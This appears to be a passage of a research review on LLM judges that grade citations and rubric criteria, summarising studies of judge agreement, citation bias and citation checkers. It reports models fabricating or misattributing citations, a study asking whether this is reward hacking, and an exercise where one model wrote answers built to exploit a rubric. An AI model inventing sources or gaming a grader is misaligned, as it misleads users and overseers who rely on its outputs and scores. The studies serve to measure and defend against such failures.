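Another way to find faulty checks without labels is to look for checks that several judges disagree on. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split existing rubrics into separate clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses after reading the judges' reasons and examples of answers they had disagreed on. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

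On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the edits raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069, from 0.577 to 0.646. This change was 0.074 higher than the change from random edits, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. However, the judges' scores came no closer to the experts'. Kendall's tau between the two groups' average scores changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

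The likely reason is that disagreement shows where a clause is ambiguous but not which reading the experts intended. If "supported" could mean "stated" or "reasonably implied", an editor can make every judge choose "stated". The judges will then agree more often, even if the experts meant "reasonably implied".

Agreement with people was slightly higher with random edits than with targeted ones in all three datasets that Han and Kim used, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the other two datasets, HealthBench and a set of chat replies, the targeted edits had no clear effect on agreement among the judges or with people. The HealthBench edits changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items, so even a useful edit might not have noticeably changed the overall result.

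Han and Kim also found that a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, applied one criterion backwards. An answer met the criterion only if it asked the user *no* follow-up questions. The judge wrote that an answer did ask such questions and should fail, but then returned "true". Rewriting the check so that "yes" always describes a good answer would avoid this error.

Human preferences can show which reading people intended. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) built rubrics from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Their first method favored criteria that often separated the two answers, some of which were poor guides to quality. Length, for example, separates many pairs, but people prefer the longer answer only about half the time.

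They then kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. On new pairs, this raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but agreement among the judges (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.499. This is the reverse of Han and Kim's result, in which judges agreed more with each other but came no closer to people. Auto-Rubric, an older method in the same comparison, had the lowest agreement among judges and the highest accuracy, at 68.7%.

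Roy and colleagues also revised rubrics to make them harder to exploit deliberately. A vague criterion such as "helpful, factual and clear" might give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. To find these weaknesses, one model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model scored them, and a third decided whether the high-scoring ones were real exploits. A repair might list what not to reward, or cap the score when evidence is missing. The program accepted an edit only if it reduced successful exploits on separate test cases without lowering agreement among the judges by more than a set amount.

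The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. The rubrics became harder to exploit but no better at predicting human preferences for ordinary answers, where accuracy stayed at about 65%. The exact attack success rates are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the exploits the third model identified.

Preference labels are also an imperfect guide for a faithfulness rubric, because people comparing two answers may choose the clearer or more confident one without opening its sources. Labels used to repair a citation check should record whether the cited source supports the claim, and a separate label should record whether the answer is helpful.

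## Studies of citations the grader does not check

A citation lets a grader check a claim only if the grader opens the source, but people and judges also react to citations that nobody opens. Evidence for this comes from records of which answers they preferred and from experiments that alter citations or ask models to supply them.

### Citations and recorded preferences

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed people's choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, made by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, made by PhD-level annotators. These graders could open the cited sources. Four open models then judged the same pairs without the sources, although their instructions included assessing "appropriate use of citations".

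The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each difference between two answers relates to the chance that the first one wins:

log-odds of winning = *b*<sub>1</sub> × (difference in variety of sources) + *b*<sub>2</sub> × (difference in number of citations) + … + adjustments for the models and topics

The terms omitted here include answer length and how much content the other answer lacks. A strong model may also cite many sources, so without the adjustments, the estimated effect of citations could include the effect of the model's other strengths.

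Each SciArena result below is the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when one difference grows by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More varied sources** | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| **More citations** | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
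| **Longer answer** | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |

People preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. These preferences are compatible because Hou and colleagues' measure of variety depends on how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. Citing five sources once each gives the same variety as citing each of them twice. With variety held fixed, a higher citation count mostly means more repetition. The judges favored variety more strongly than people did, but they disagreed about the number of citations.

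On ResearchQA, people again preferred more variety and fewer citations. They also penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list, by 10 points per standard deviation. None of the four judges clearly penalized this mismatch, though a grader can see it without opening a source.

The regression can't show that citations caused any of these preferences. Careful writing, for example, might produce both varied sources and a better answer. The regression also assumes that each extra citation has the same effect on the log-odds, and it can't show whether the human graders opened the sources.

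In an experiment on ResearchQA that came closer to testing causes, researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair but left its text unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered all four judges' preference for the damaged answer by 6–20 points. Swapping the links between references makes claims the hardest for readers to check, but it lowered preference by only 2–4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges. The judges also reacted more strongly to incorrect past years than to impossible future ones. They evidently respond to how a reference list looks, but the experiment doesn't show that they assess whether the references are valid.

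Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked at whether users reward citations that don't support the claim. Users of a public website put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and cast about 12,000 votes for the better answer. For some 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it.

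Answers with more supporting citations won more often (a regression coefficient of 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Each coefficient means that the odds of winning rise by about a third per unit on the study's normalized scale. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. This analysis is also correlational, and a model produced the labels. Still, a reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

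Users in this study favored answers with more citations, while the researchers on SciArena favored fewer. This may be partly because the studies counted citations differently. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources, which reflects the variety of sources more than how often each is cited. Members of the public may also be reassured by a long list of sources that a specialist might find cluttered.

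### Real and fabricated citations on true and false claims

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) changes the citation while keeping the claim the same. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has about 220,000 prompts that combine true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations. The benchmark tests how models respond to a cited claim, not how they grade an answer, so it is indirect evidence about judges.

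Adding a citation, real or fabricated, raised the error rate of all seven models tested, averaged over true and false claims. The error rate was highest for true claims with fabricated citations, 3–22 percentage points above the rate for true claims with no citation. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points with real citations and 19.6 with fabricated ones, so most of the effect came from having a citation at all.

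On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors in three models, increased them in three others and made little difference in the seventh, so a citation doesn't make every model more willing to agree. The journal's prestige had no consistent effect, and invented citations to obscure journals did about as much harm as those to famous ones.

The results for true claims are hard to interpret because the grader, Qwen3-8B, gave each response a single yes/no label for hallucination. That label doesn't distinguish denying a true claim from accepting it but repeating the fake source as genuine. Error rates were highest for general knowledge, but the "real" citations in that domain came from other fields and didn't match the claims, so the comparison between real and fabricated citations is weakest there.

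### Invented authority and confident tone

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested judges directly. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA. In one set of 500 pairs, the incorrect answer claimed invented scholarly support. In another 500, the incorrect answer had an assertive tone and the correct one a hesitant tone. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer, where guessing would give 50%:

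| Judge | Assertive tone | Invented authority | Invented authority, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 93% | 51% | 75% |

The paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered answers, but the first column can stand in for it. Since the questions came from the same source, the judges probably knew most of the correct answers and chose wrongly because of the invented support.

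The warning, which was added to the prompt, described the bias before the judge made its choice. It worked better than asking the judge to review its choice afterwards. Of 106 errors by Claude Opus 4.6, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. In a typical failed review, the judge noted that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice was unbiased.

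Smaller judges can be more sensitive to tone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7–9 billion parameters each compare pairs of summaries with the same content. Making one summary more assertive moved 4–11% of verdicts towards it. When the prompt named four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency), the shift grew to 8–14%. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency give judges more room to reward an assertive tone.

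The shift was at most 2% when the judge first had to record quoted evidence for each criterion and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This is more encouraging than the small gains from evidence in the RULERS experiments, but the study reports no confidence intervals. Its judges also correctly declared most equivalent pairs a tie under this method, but this doesn't show how well the method would find the better of two unequal summaries.

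Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a related effect with 14 judges that checked answers against images. Adding an ordinary, plausible explanation lowered the average flaw-catch rate from 42% to 30% but raised the sound-pass rate from 77% to 87%. Youden's *J* barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.17, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The explanations mostly made the judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

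Explanations that weren't specific to the answer did not have this effect. A citation attached to a specific claim may therefore sway a judge more than a general statement that the answer is well sourced, though the experiment didn't include citations.

### Asking for citations

Asking for citations can also affect the model that writes the answer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether this makes models invent sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

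The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medical literature. A third asked about well-known works, a third about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. The main experiment used four versions of each of three open-weight models, which had 8 to 70 billion parameters and no search tool. One was a base version, trained only to predict text, and the other three were post-trained versions, trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

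Each version answered every question under four prompts:

- The first asked only the question.
- The second also asked for at least two citations.
- The third asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.
- The fourth said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. The model's estimates for the first two prompts were:

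| | Question only | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base versions** | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| **Post-trained versions** | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The request raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained versions than in base versions. Each version's weights stayed the same, so the change in prompt must have caused the change in its answers.

The base versions rarely cited anything, so the fall in their rate doesn't mean they were more careful. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Naboulsi later added three models, including a base version of Qwen2.5-72B that behaved like the post-trained ones. Its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. With all 15 models, the difference between the base and post-trained groups was 41.5 points, and the rise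 in the post-trained versions was almost the same as before.

The third prompt asked for longer answers, which have room for more citations, to test whether length alone explained the effect. It didn't, because post-trained versions fabricated citations in 45% of answers when asked for length and 74% when asked for citations. The number of citations explains more of the effect, since every extra citation is another chance to invent one. In the 15-model analysis, adjusting for that number reduced the odds ratio for the difference between the groups from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of asking for citations from the effect of their number, because asking for citations increases the number.

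By contrast, permission to admit uncertainty reduced citing. Across all 12 versions, 32% of answers to the fourth prompt contained a citation, compared with 68% when the prompt contained only the question. This fits the earlier argument that a citation requirement needs to come with credit for admitting ignorance.

### Was it reward hacking?

Post-training raised fabrication about as steeply for well-known works as for real but obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted the sharpest rise for obscure works, where models might be especially likely to invent a reference. The estimated rate for those works rose from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones. The 12-model test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. The 15-model test had an 83% chance and also found no such effect.

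Most of the increase appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage doesn't use a reward score, so the timing doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that rewards taught the models to fabricate.

Naboulsi also tested what a careless grader would reward by training a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the sources existed. The scoring model preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time on a family of models not used in its training. This fell to 52%, with most pairs tied, when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scoring model was rewarding the number of citations rather than how convincing the fake ones were. It is a stand-in built for the study, not a reward model that a developer used.

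The paper's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions. A model that tries to comply with a request for sources but cannot look them up may invent some, even if no reward ever encouraged this. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training.

### How reliable were the fabrication rates?

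Naboulsi first used a program to look up each citation in databases of papers and court cases. On a sample of 50 citations, the program matched hand labels only 46% of the time. A language-model judge with web search then reviewed the citations the program had not confirmed, which raised agreement to 96%. But 88% of the sampled citations were real, so a judge that called every citation real would have agreed with the labels that often.

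A second sample of 150 was a better test because it contained more fabrications. Weighted to reflect the full set, accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. The combined system caught 78% of the fabricated citations, but it also labeled many real ones as fabricated. Naboulsi was the only annotator for both samples, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the labels.

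In the second sample, eight of the 20 citations that the program had confirmed as real were also found to be fabricated. The judge therefore reviewed 6,852 more citations that the program had confirmed and found that 27% were fabricated. The figures above include this correction. Without it, the 47.8-point difference falls to 33.5 points, and the 28-point gap between asking for citations and asking for length falls to 12.6. The direction of both results is secure, but their size depends heavily on how the citations are checked.

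The judge's behavior also changed during the study. Partway through 31,980 judgments, the share it made without recording any effort to verify the citation rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. The judge later resumed looking things up as often as before, but it still called 50% of citations fabricated. Naboulsi could not establish why.

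Such drift could distort the main comparison if it affected answers to some prompts more than others. A test that divided the judgments into three periods found no clear sign of this. A second test, based on how much the judge had looked up, found a difference only for the prompt that allowed uncertainty. Naboulsi also had the judge repeat 500 earlier judgments with identical prompts, and about one in six verdicts changed. A judge that searches the live web can therefore become stricter or more lenient even if its rubric stays the same.

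The judge never applied the label to a real work cited for a claim it doesn't support, so the study measures whether sources exist, not whether they support the claims. The judge would probably not have flagged an answer like Answer C, which cites a real bus-lane report for an invented figure.

### Consequences for a rubric

The judging experiments suggest that if a rubric gives points for "citing authoritative sources" and the judge can't open them, invented support could earn those points. Naboulsi's experiment suggests that asking for sources could also make a model without search invent more support. Such a criterion may therefore increase the fabrication it was meant to catch.

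None of these studies trained a model on such a rubric, so the increase is a prediction. It is consistent with the earlier calculation for rubrics that require only that a citation be present.

If the judge can't open the sources, the safer rubric gives no credit for citations and warns the judge that a named study or institution is not evidence. The warning helped all three judges that Yin and colleagues tested, although Gemma still chose the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the judge can open the sources, the rubric should give credit for how well they support the claims, regardless of how many are cited.

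### Models that can search

Naboulsi's fabrication rates may not apply to current search products, since none of the models in that study could look anything up. A model with web search can find real pages to cite, and a program can confirm that the links open, but a real page may still not support the claim.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected ten search models' answers to 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, and a judge model compared 761,495 citations with their sources. For about 31% of the citations, the answer seriously distorted the page or made a claim that the page didn't contain. About 27% of the citations were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

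Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12% of citations, but 30% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. For GPT-5, the figures were 42% and 8%. Claude Haiku would therefore score higher on a rubric that checks only whether sources support the claims, and GPT-5 would score higher on one that checks only the type of source.

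Models with search don't always read the pages they cite. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations the same search results. They answered from the short previews without opening any page 3–76% of the time, depending on the configuration. These answers had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model opened and cited a page. The comparison pools all the configurations, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap. Both rates are far lower than those of Seo and colleagues, but the two studies used different questions and definitions.

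Search and link checks do much more to reduce invented sources than to reduce unsupported claims, since all the citations Seo and colleagues assessed led to real pages.

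## Tests of how well judges check citations

Several studies have measured how well judges can tell whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it. Their results depend on how the test splits up the answer, which text the judge reads, and how many of the citations support their claims.

### The procedure

A complete check has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pick out the central claims.
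3. Match each claim with the citations meant to support it.
4. Test whether each link opens.
5. Decide whether the page is relevant to the claim.
6. Decide whether the page states or entails the claim.

A program can match citations and test links, and a judge usually checks whether the sources support the claims. Two measures summarize the results. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims.

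Precision needs an exact rule for claims with several citations. The grading prompt in *InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes scientific surveys, counts a citation if it supports the claim by itself, or if the citations support the claim together but would not without it.

Suppose a longer answer about the bus lanes draws on three sources. The city's report gives the fall from 42 to 38 minutes, a neighboring town's report gives a fall from 35 to 34, and a survey found that 70% of bus drivers like the lanes.

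| Claim | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average trip fell from 42 to 38 minutes. | City report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The neighboring town saw a smaller fall. | City report, town report | Yes, but only by both together | 2 of 2 |
| Passenger numbers rose. | City report | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most bus drivers like the lanes. | Survey, city report | Yes, by the survey alone | 1 of 2 |

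The citations support three of the four claims, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision for each claim and averages the results, which gives 63% here.

An uncited claim lowers recall but not precision. An answer with one well-cited claim and nine uncited ones has 100% precision and 10% recall. The rubric proposed earlier in effect requires 100% recall on the central claims. If the user asked only whether the lanes cut journey times, the first claim in the answer about the lanes is the central one, and that answer passes despite its error about passengers.

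Many checkers compare each claim with one citation at a time, so they fail claims that need several sources. In the example, such a checker would reject both citations for the comparison with the town, and the same answer's recall would drop to 50% and its precision to 33%. The *InsightRAG* rule avoids this but can reject every citation for a supported claim. For example, an answer might cite three cities' reports for the claim that bus lanes worked in at least two cities. No report is enough alone, but any two are, so the rule counts none of the three citations.

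### What each step can miss

Errors begin with how the text is split for checking. Some older metrics check whole sentences, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) points out that this fails a sentence with two facts if its source supports only one of them. Such metrics favor unnaturally short sentences. Splitting the text into smaller claims solves this but gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

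The judge may also pick different central claims than a person would, so it can leave a central claim unchecked even if it reads sources well. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to choose five to eight central claims per report and check their citations, and the experts' choices often didn't match the judge's. When both assessed the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for recall and 75% for precision, and the judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

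Evaluations use different rules for matching claims with citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public evaluation of search-and-answer systems, includes a sample answer with three consecutive sentences about unequal access to sport. Only the last has a citation. The evaluation links each sentence to its own citations, so it counts the first two as uncited. The parser described in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation to the uncited sentences before it, so it would check all three against the same source.

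A link test passes any page that loads and can fail a sound citation behind a paywall. Looking up titles in databases has similar limits. Naboulsi's lookup program agreed poorly with hand labels, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent works from works its databases didn't cover. Finding the title is also not enough, because a citation can pair a real title with another work's authors. Naboulsi counted such a citation as fabricated, since no such work exists.

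A relevance check passes any page on the right topic, even the calculus textbook that contradicts the claim about a finite Taylor series.

The support check depends on how much of the source the judge reads. According to the *InsightRAG* prompt, a citation entry is usually a title, link or other metadata, not the full paper. A judge can't confirm a specific figure from that. Hwang and colleagues give at most half credit when only a title is available. Cutting a long page short may also remove the supporting passage. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that reading only a fixed-length opening makes the share of unsupported citations look several times larger. They instead check the whole passage with a sliding window.

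A test that compares an answer's citations with a list of correct ones can also mark a valid citation wrong, because the same fact may appear in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) rescored 91 systems to give credit for equivalent quotes and combinations of quotes. This reversed the order of about 11% of the pairs among the 65 competitive systems.

None of the six steps catches errors in the source itself. Answer B would pass them all even if the city had timed its buses inaccurately. A rubric meant to measure truth needs another check, such as whether a second, independent source supports the claim.

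### Eight judges on the same citations

Leung and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of judges on relevance and support. They started with a long model-written report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. The 19 kinds of alteration included wrong dates, reversed causes and links to unrelated pages. This produced 624 claim-citation pairs, each with one decision on relevance and one on support.

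Six models labeled all 1,248 decisions, and a person reviewed every one. The models were unanimous on 870, and the person settled the other 378 (263 about relevance and 115 about support). Eight judges then graded the same pairs. F1 combines the share of good citations that a judge passes with the share of the citations it passes that are good. Costs are multiples of the cheapest judge's cost per decision.

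| Judge | Cost | F1 on relevance | F1 on support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) |
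| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) |

More expensive judges were not reliably better. On support, all the intervals overlap, and Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges are statistically indistinguishable. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the judges graded the same pairs, and a pair-by-pair test might find differences even though the intervals overlap.

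The differences are clearer on relevance, and the wording of the check may explain part of them. All eight judges were too strict, passing 43–72% of the pairs when 79% were relevant. The prompt asked whether the page covers the same topic, but also whether it provides "supporting information for the claims". A judge that applies the second question will fail the calculus textbook on relevance as well as on support. Leung and colleagues found that this overlap was the most common cause of disagreement about relevance among the models that labeled the data. A rubric should therefore ask about topic and support in separate checks.

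Of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, but both had helped label the data, so their scores may be slightly inflated. On the 378 decisions that the person settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance. On support, Opus fell from 0.750 to 0.672, and GPT-5.4-mini took the lead by rising from 0.671 to 0.780. The support ranking is too unstable to use for choosing a judge.

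The judges caught about 86% of the most subtly altered claims, such as those crediting the wrong person, and nearly all outright negations. Their more common mistake was rejecting citations that supported the claim.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

Leung and colleagues kept the share of supported pairs in this test low, at 18.4%, to make the test hard. With so few good citations, F1 can hide large differences between judges, as it does with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper gives their false-negative rates in figures. The approximate false-positive rates below are calculated from those rates, the F1 scores and the share of supported pairs.

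| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| **F1 on support** | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| **Supported citations rejected (false negatives)** | 18.3% | 47.0% |
| **Unsupported citations accepted (false positives)** | about 14% | about 2% |

Of the 115 supported pairs, GPT-5.4-mini passed about 94, but it passed about 71 unsupported ones too, so only 57% of its passes were correct. GPT-OSS-120B passed only 61 of the supported pairs but 12 unsupported ones, so 84% of its passes were correct. Errors lowered the two judges' F1 scores by about the same amount, though GPT-5.4-mini accepted too many unsupported pairs and GPT-OSS-120B rejected too many supported ones.

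They wouldn't be the same size on other data. If 75% of the citations were supported and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 0.88 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.69 for GPT-OSS-120B. As a training reward, GPT-5.4-mini gives the stronger signal by the earlier formula, with a *J* of about 0.68 against 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. But it accepts one bad citation in seven, which gives a model more errors to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B would leave nearly half of all well-supported claims unrewarded, and a model trained on its verdicts might learn to cite less or to hedge.

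Goo and colleagues found similar differences in strictness among five automatic checkers. They ran all five on the same cited answers, which four open models had written using two research systems and a plain prompt. The most lenient checker put the share of unsupported citations at about 3% and the strictest at up to 18%. Three of the checkers also graded the same 300 cited sentences. They largely agreed on which citations were supported, but another checker accepted 60–80% of the citations that one flagged.

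These three checkers differ mainly in strictness. Each can give a score instead of a yes or no, and on 208 human-labeled pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, their scores separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. At its normal setting, AttrScore-3B passed 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest checker, a DeBERTa model, passed 25% of the supported claims and caught 97% of the unsupported ones.

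Error rates from one test may not apply to other citations. The DeBERTa model passed only 25% of the supported claims in SciFact. At that rate it should flag at least 75% of any set of citations, but it flagged less than a fifth of those in the models' answers, which must have been much easier to judge than the SciFact pairs. Goo and colleagues set a threshold for AttrScore to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using mismatched passages from the same paper as the unsupported examples. With that threshold, it caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is on the right topic but doesn't back the claim. Leung and colleagues' altered claims may likewise be easier or harder to judge than the mistakes that models make by themselves.

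Judges can agree closely with people in a narrower field. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, a judge assessed whether each cited law or case existed, whether the report described it faithfully and whether it applied. The judge's labels matched an expert's with a kappa of 0.82.

Human labels vary too. In comparisons by Hwang and colleagues, the judge and the experts agreed on which of two reports had better citation recall 63% of the time when the experts knew the general area. Agreement was 53% when the experts had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew in depth. Experts who wrote the questions may have expected fuller support for each claim. The samples were small (60 and 75 comparisons), but a developer should still decide whose standard the judge is meant to match.

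### More searches, less support

Onweller and colleagues used the same three checks (link, relevance and support) to grade 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. Almost all the links worked, and for the 11 commercial models, 81–96% of the cited pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them, so checking only links and relevance would have missed most of the problem.

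They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claim-citation pairs that passed the support check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| **10** | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| **50** | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| **150** | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models attribute information to the wrong sources more often as they collect more sources. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support.

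The judge's mistakes probably didn't create the trend. If its error rates were the same at every level of search, they would make the measured fall smaller than the real one. But the error rates could have changed, for instance if longer reports led the models to cite longer pages. The absolute levels are less certain, because Onweller and colleagues calibrated the support check by reviewing only 50–100 judgments by hand, and the judges in the later comparison by Leung and colleagues rejected 18–47% of good citations. The checker also compares each claim with one source at a time, so it would fail a claim that combines several sources, and longer research may produce more such claims.

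In a rubric, rewarding thoroughness can conflict with rewarding well-supported claims. A developer who gives more points for covering many sources should check whether this makes claims less well supported.

### Choosing the more faithful answer

Judges also compare pairs of answers, which tests a different skill. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench from 2,000 pairs of answers to questions or requests for summaries, each with a source text. The judge must apply four criteria in order:

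1. If one answer declines to respond, decide whether the source contains enough to answer.
2. If both respond, prefer the more faithful one.
3. If both are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are also equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

In one pair, the user asks who has the first pick in the basketball draft, and the source covers the 2015 draft. Both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. One also claims that the Los Angeles Lakers had the first pick in 2018, which isn't in the source, so the judge should choose the other answer.

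The best of the 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% over all the pairs. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it makes the right choice with the answers in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Letting judges do more computation before deciding did not reliably help and sometimes lowered their scores.

This result is from early 2025 and is weak evidence about the strongest current judges. The score also covers all four criteria, so part of the shortfall comes from judgments about completeness and brevity. Rubrics can still use the same order of criteria. Under that order, thoroughness can't make up for an unsupported claim, and a refusal like Answer D loses whenever the source answers the question.

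### Grading with and without a citation requirement

The most direct way to test a citation requirement is to grade the same answers with and without the requirement in the rubric, then compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. No published study appears to have done this, so the case for the requirement rests on the theory and on indirect evidence.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested each of three judges with and without the source, keeping the answers and instructions the same. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. The strongest judge without the source did much worse than the weakest judge with it, although list prices differed at least tenfold.

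These figures correspond to a *J* of 0.13–0.17 without the source and 0.55–0.59 with it. The earlier worked example assumed 0.15 and 0.8, so its first value was about right but its second was too high.

One case from the study resembles Answer D. Someone asked for the average cost of a second-floor extension and was told that the passages didn't settle the question. The judge found no error in three attempts without the passages, but when given them, it pointed out that one passage gave a range of $100–300 per square foot.

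Withholding the source didn't always make the judge lenient, though. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to look for errors in news summaries without seeing the article, it flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. Reading the article mainly stopped it from rejecting correct sentences, so a high failure rate from a judge without sources isn't a sign that it is catching unsupported claims.

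Kumar and colleagues also tested what to show the judge, with several results that bear on a citation check:

- **The wrong source is worse than none.** Given a source from a different question, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Errors in matching claims with citations could therefore do real damage.
- **A short excerpt can be enough if it is the right one.** The three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text but let the judge find 98% as many errors as the full source did, with slightly more false complaints. An excerpt chosen for relevance is safer than the first few thousand characters of a page.
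- **A model answer can mislead.** Adding a correct reference summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because the judge flagged true sentences that the reference left out. On questions with one correct answer, a reference helped.

In another test, the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for each error it reported. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found dropped by only half a percentage point. This supports making the judge point to evidence, but it doesn't show the effect of requiring citations in the answer.

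Giving the judge a source helped little on summaries of long documents, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passage. The study's theory predicted the size of the effects poorly, since only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the criterion they had set in advance.

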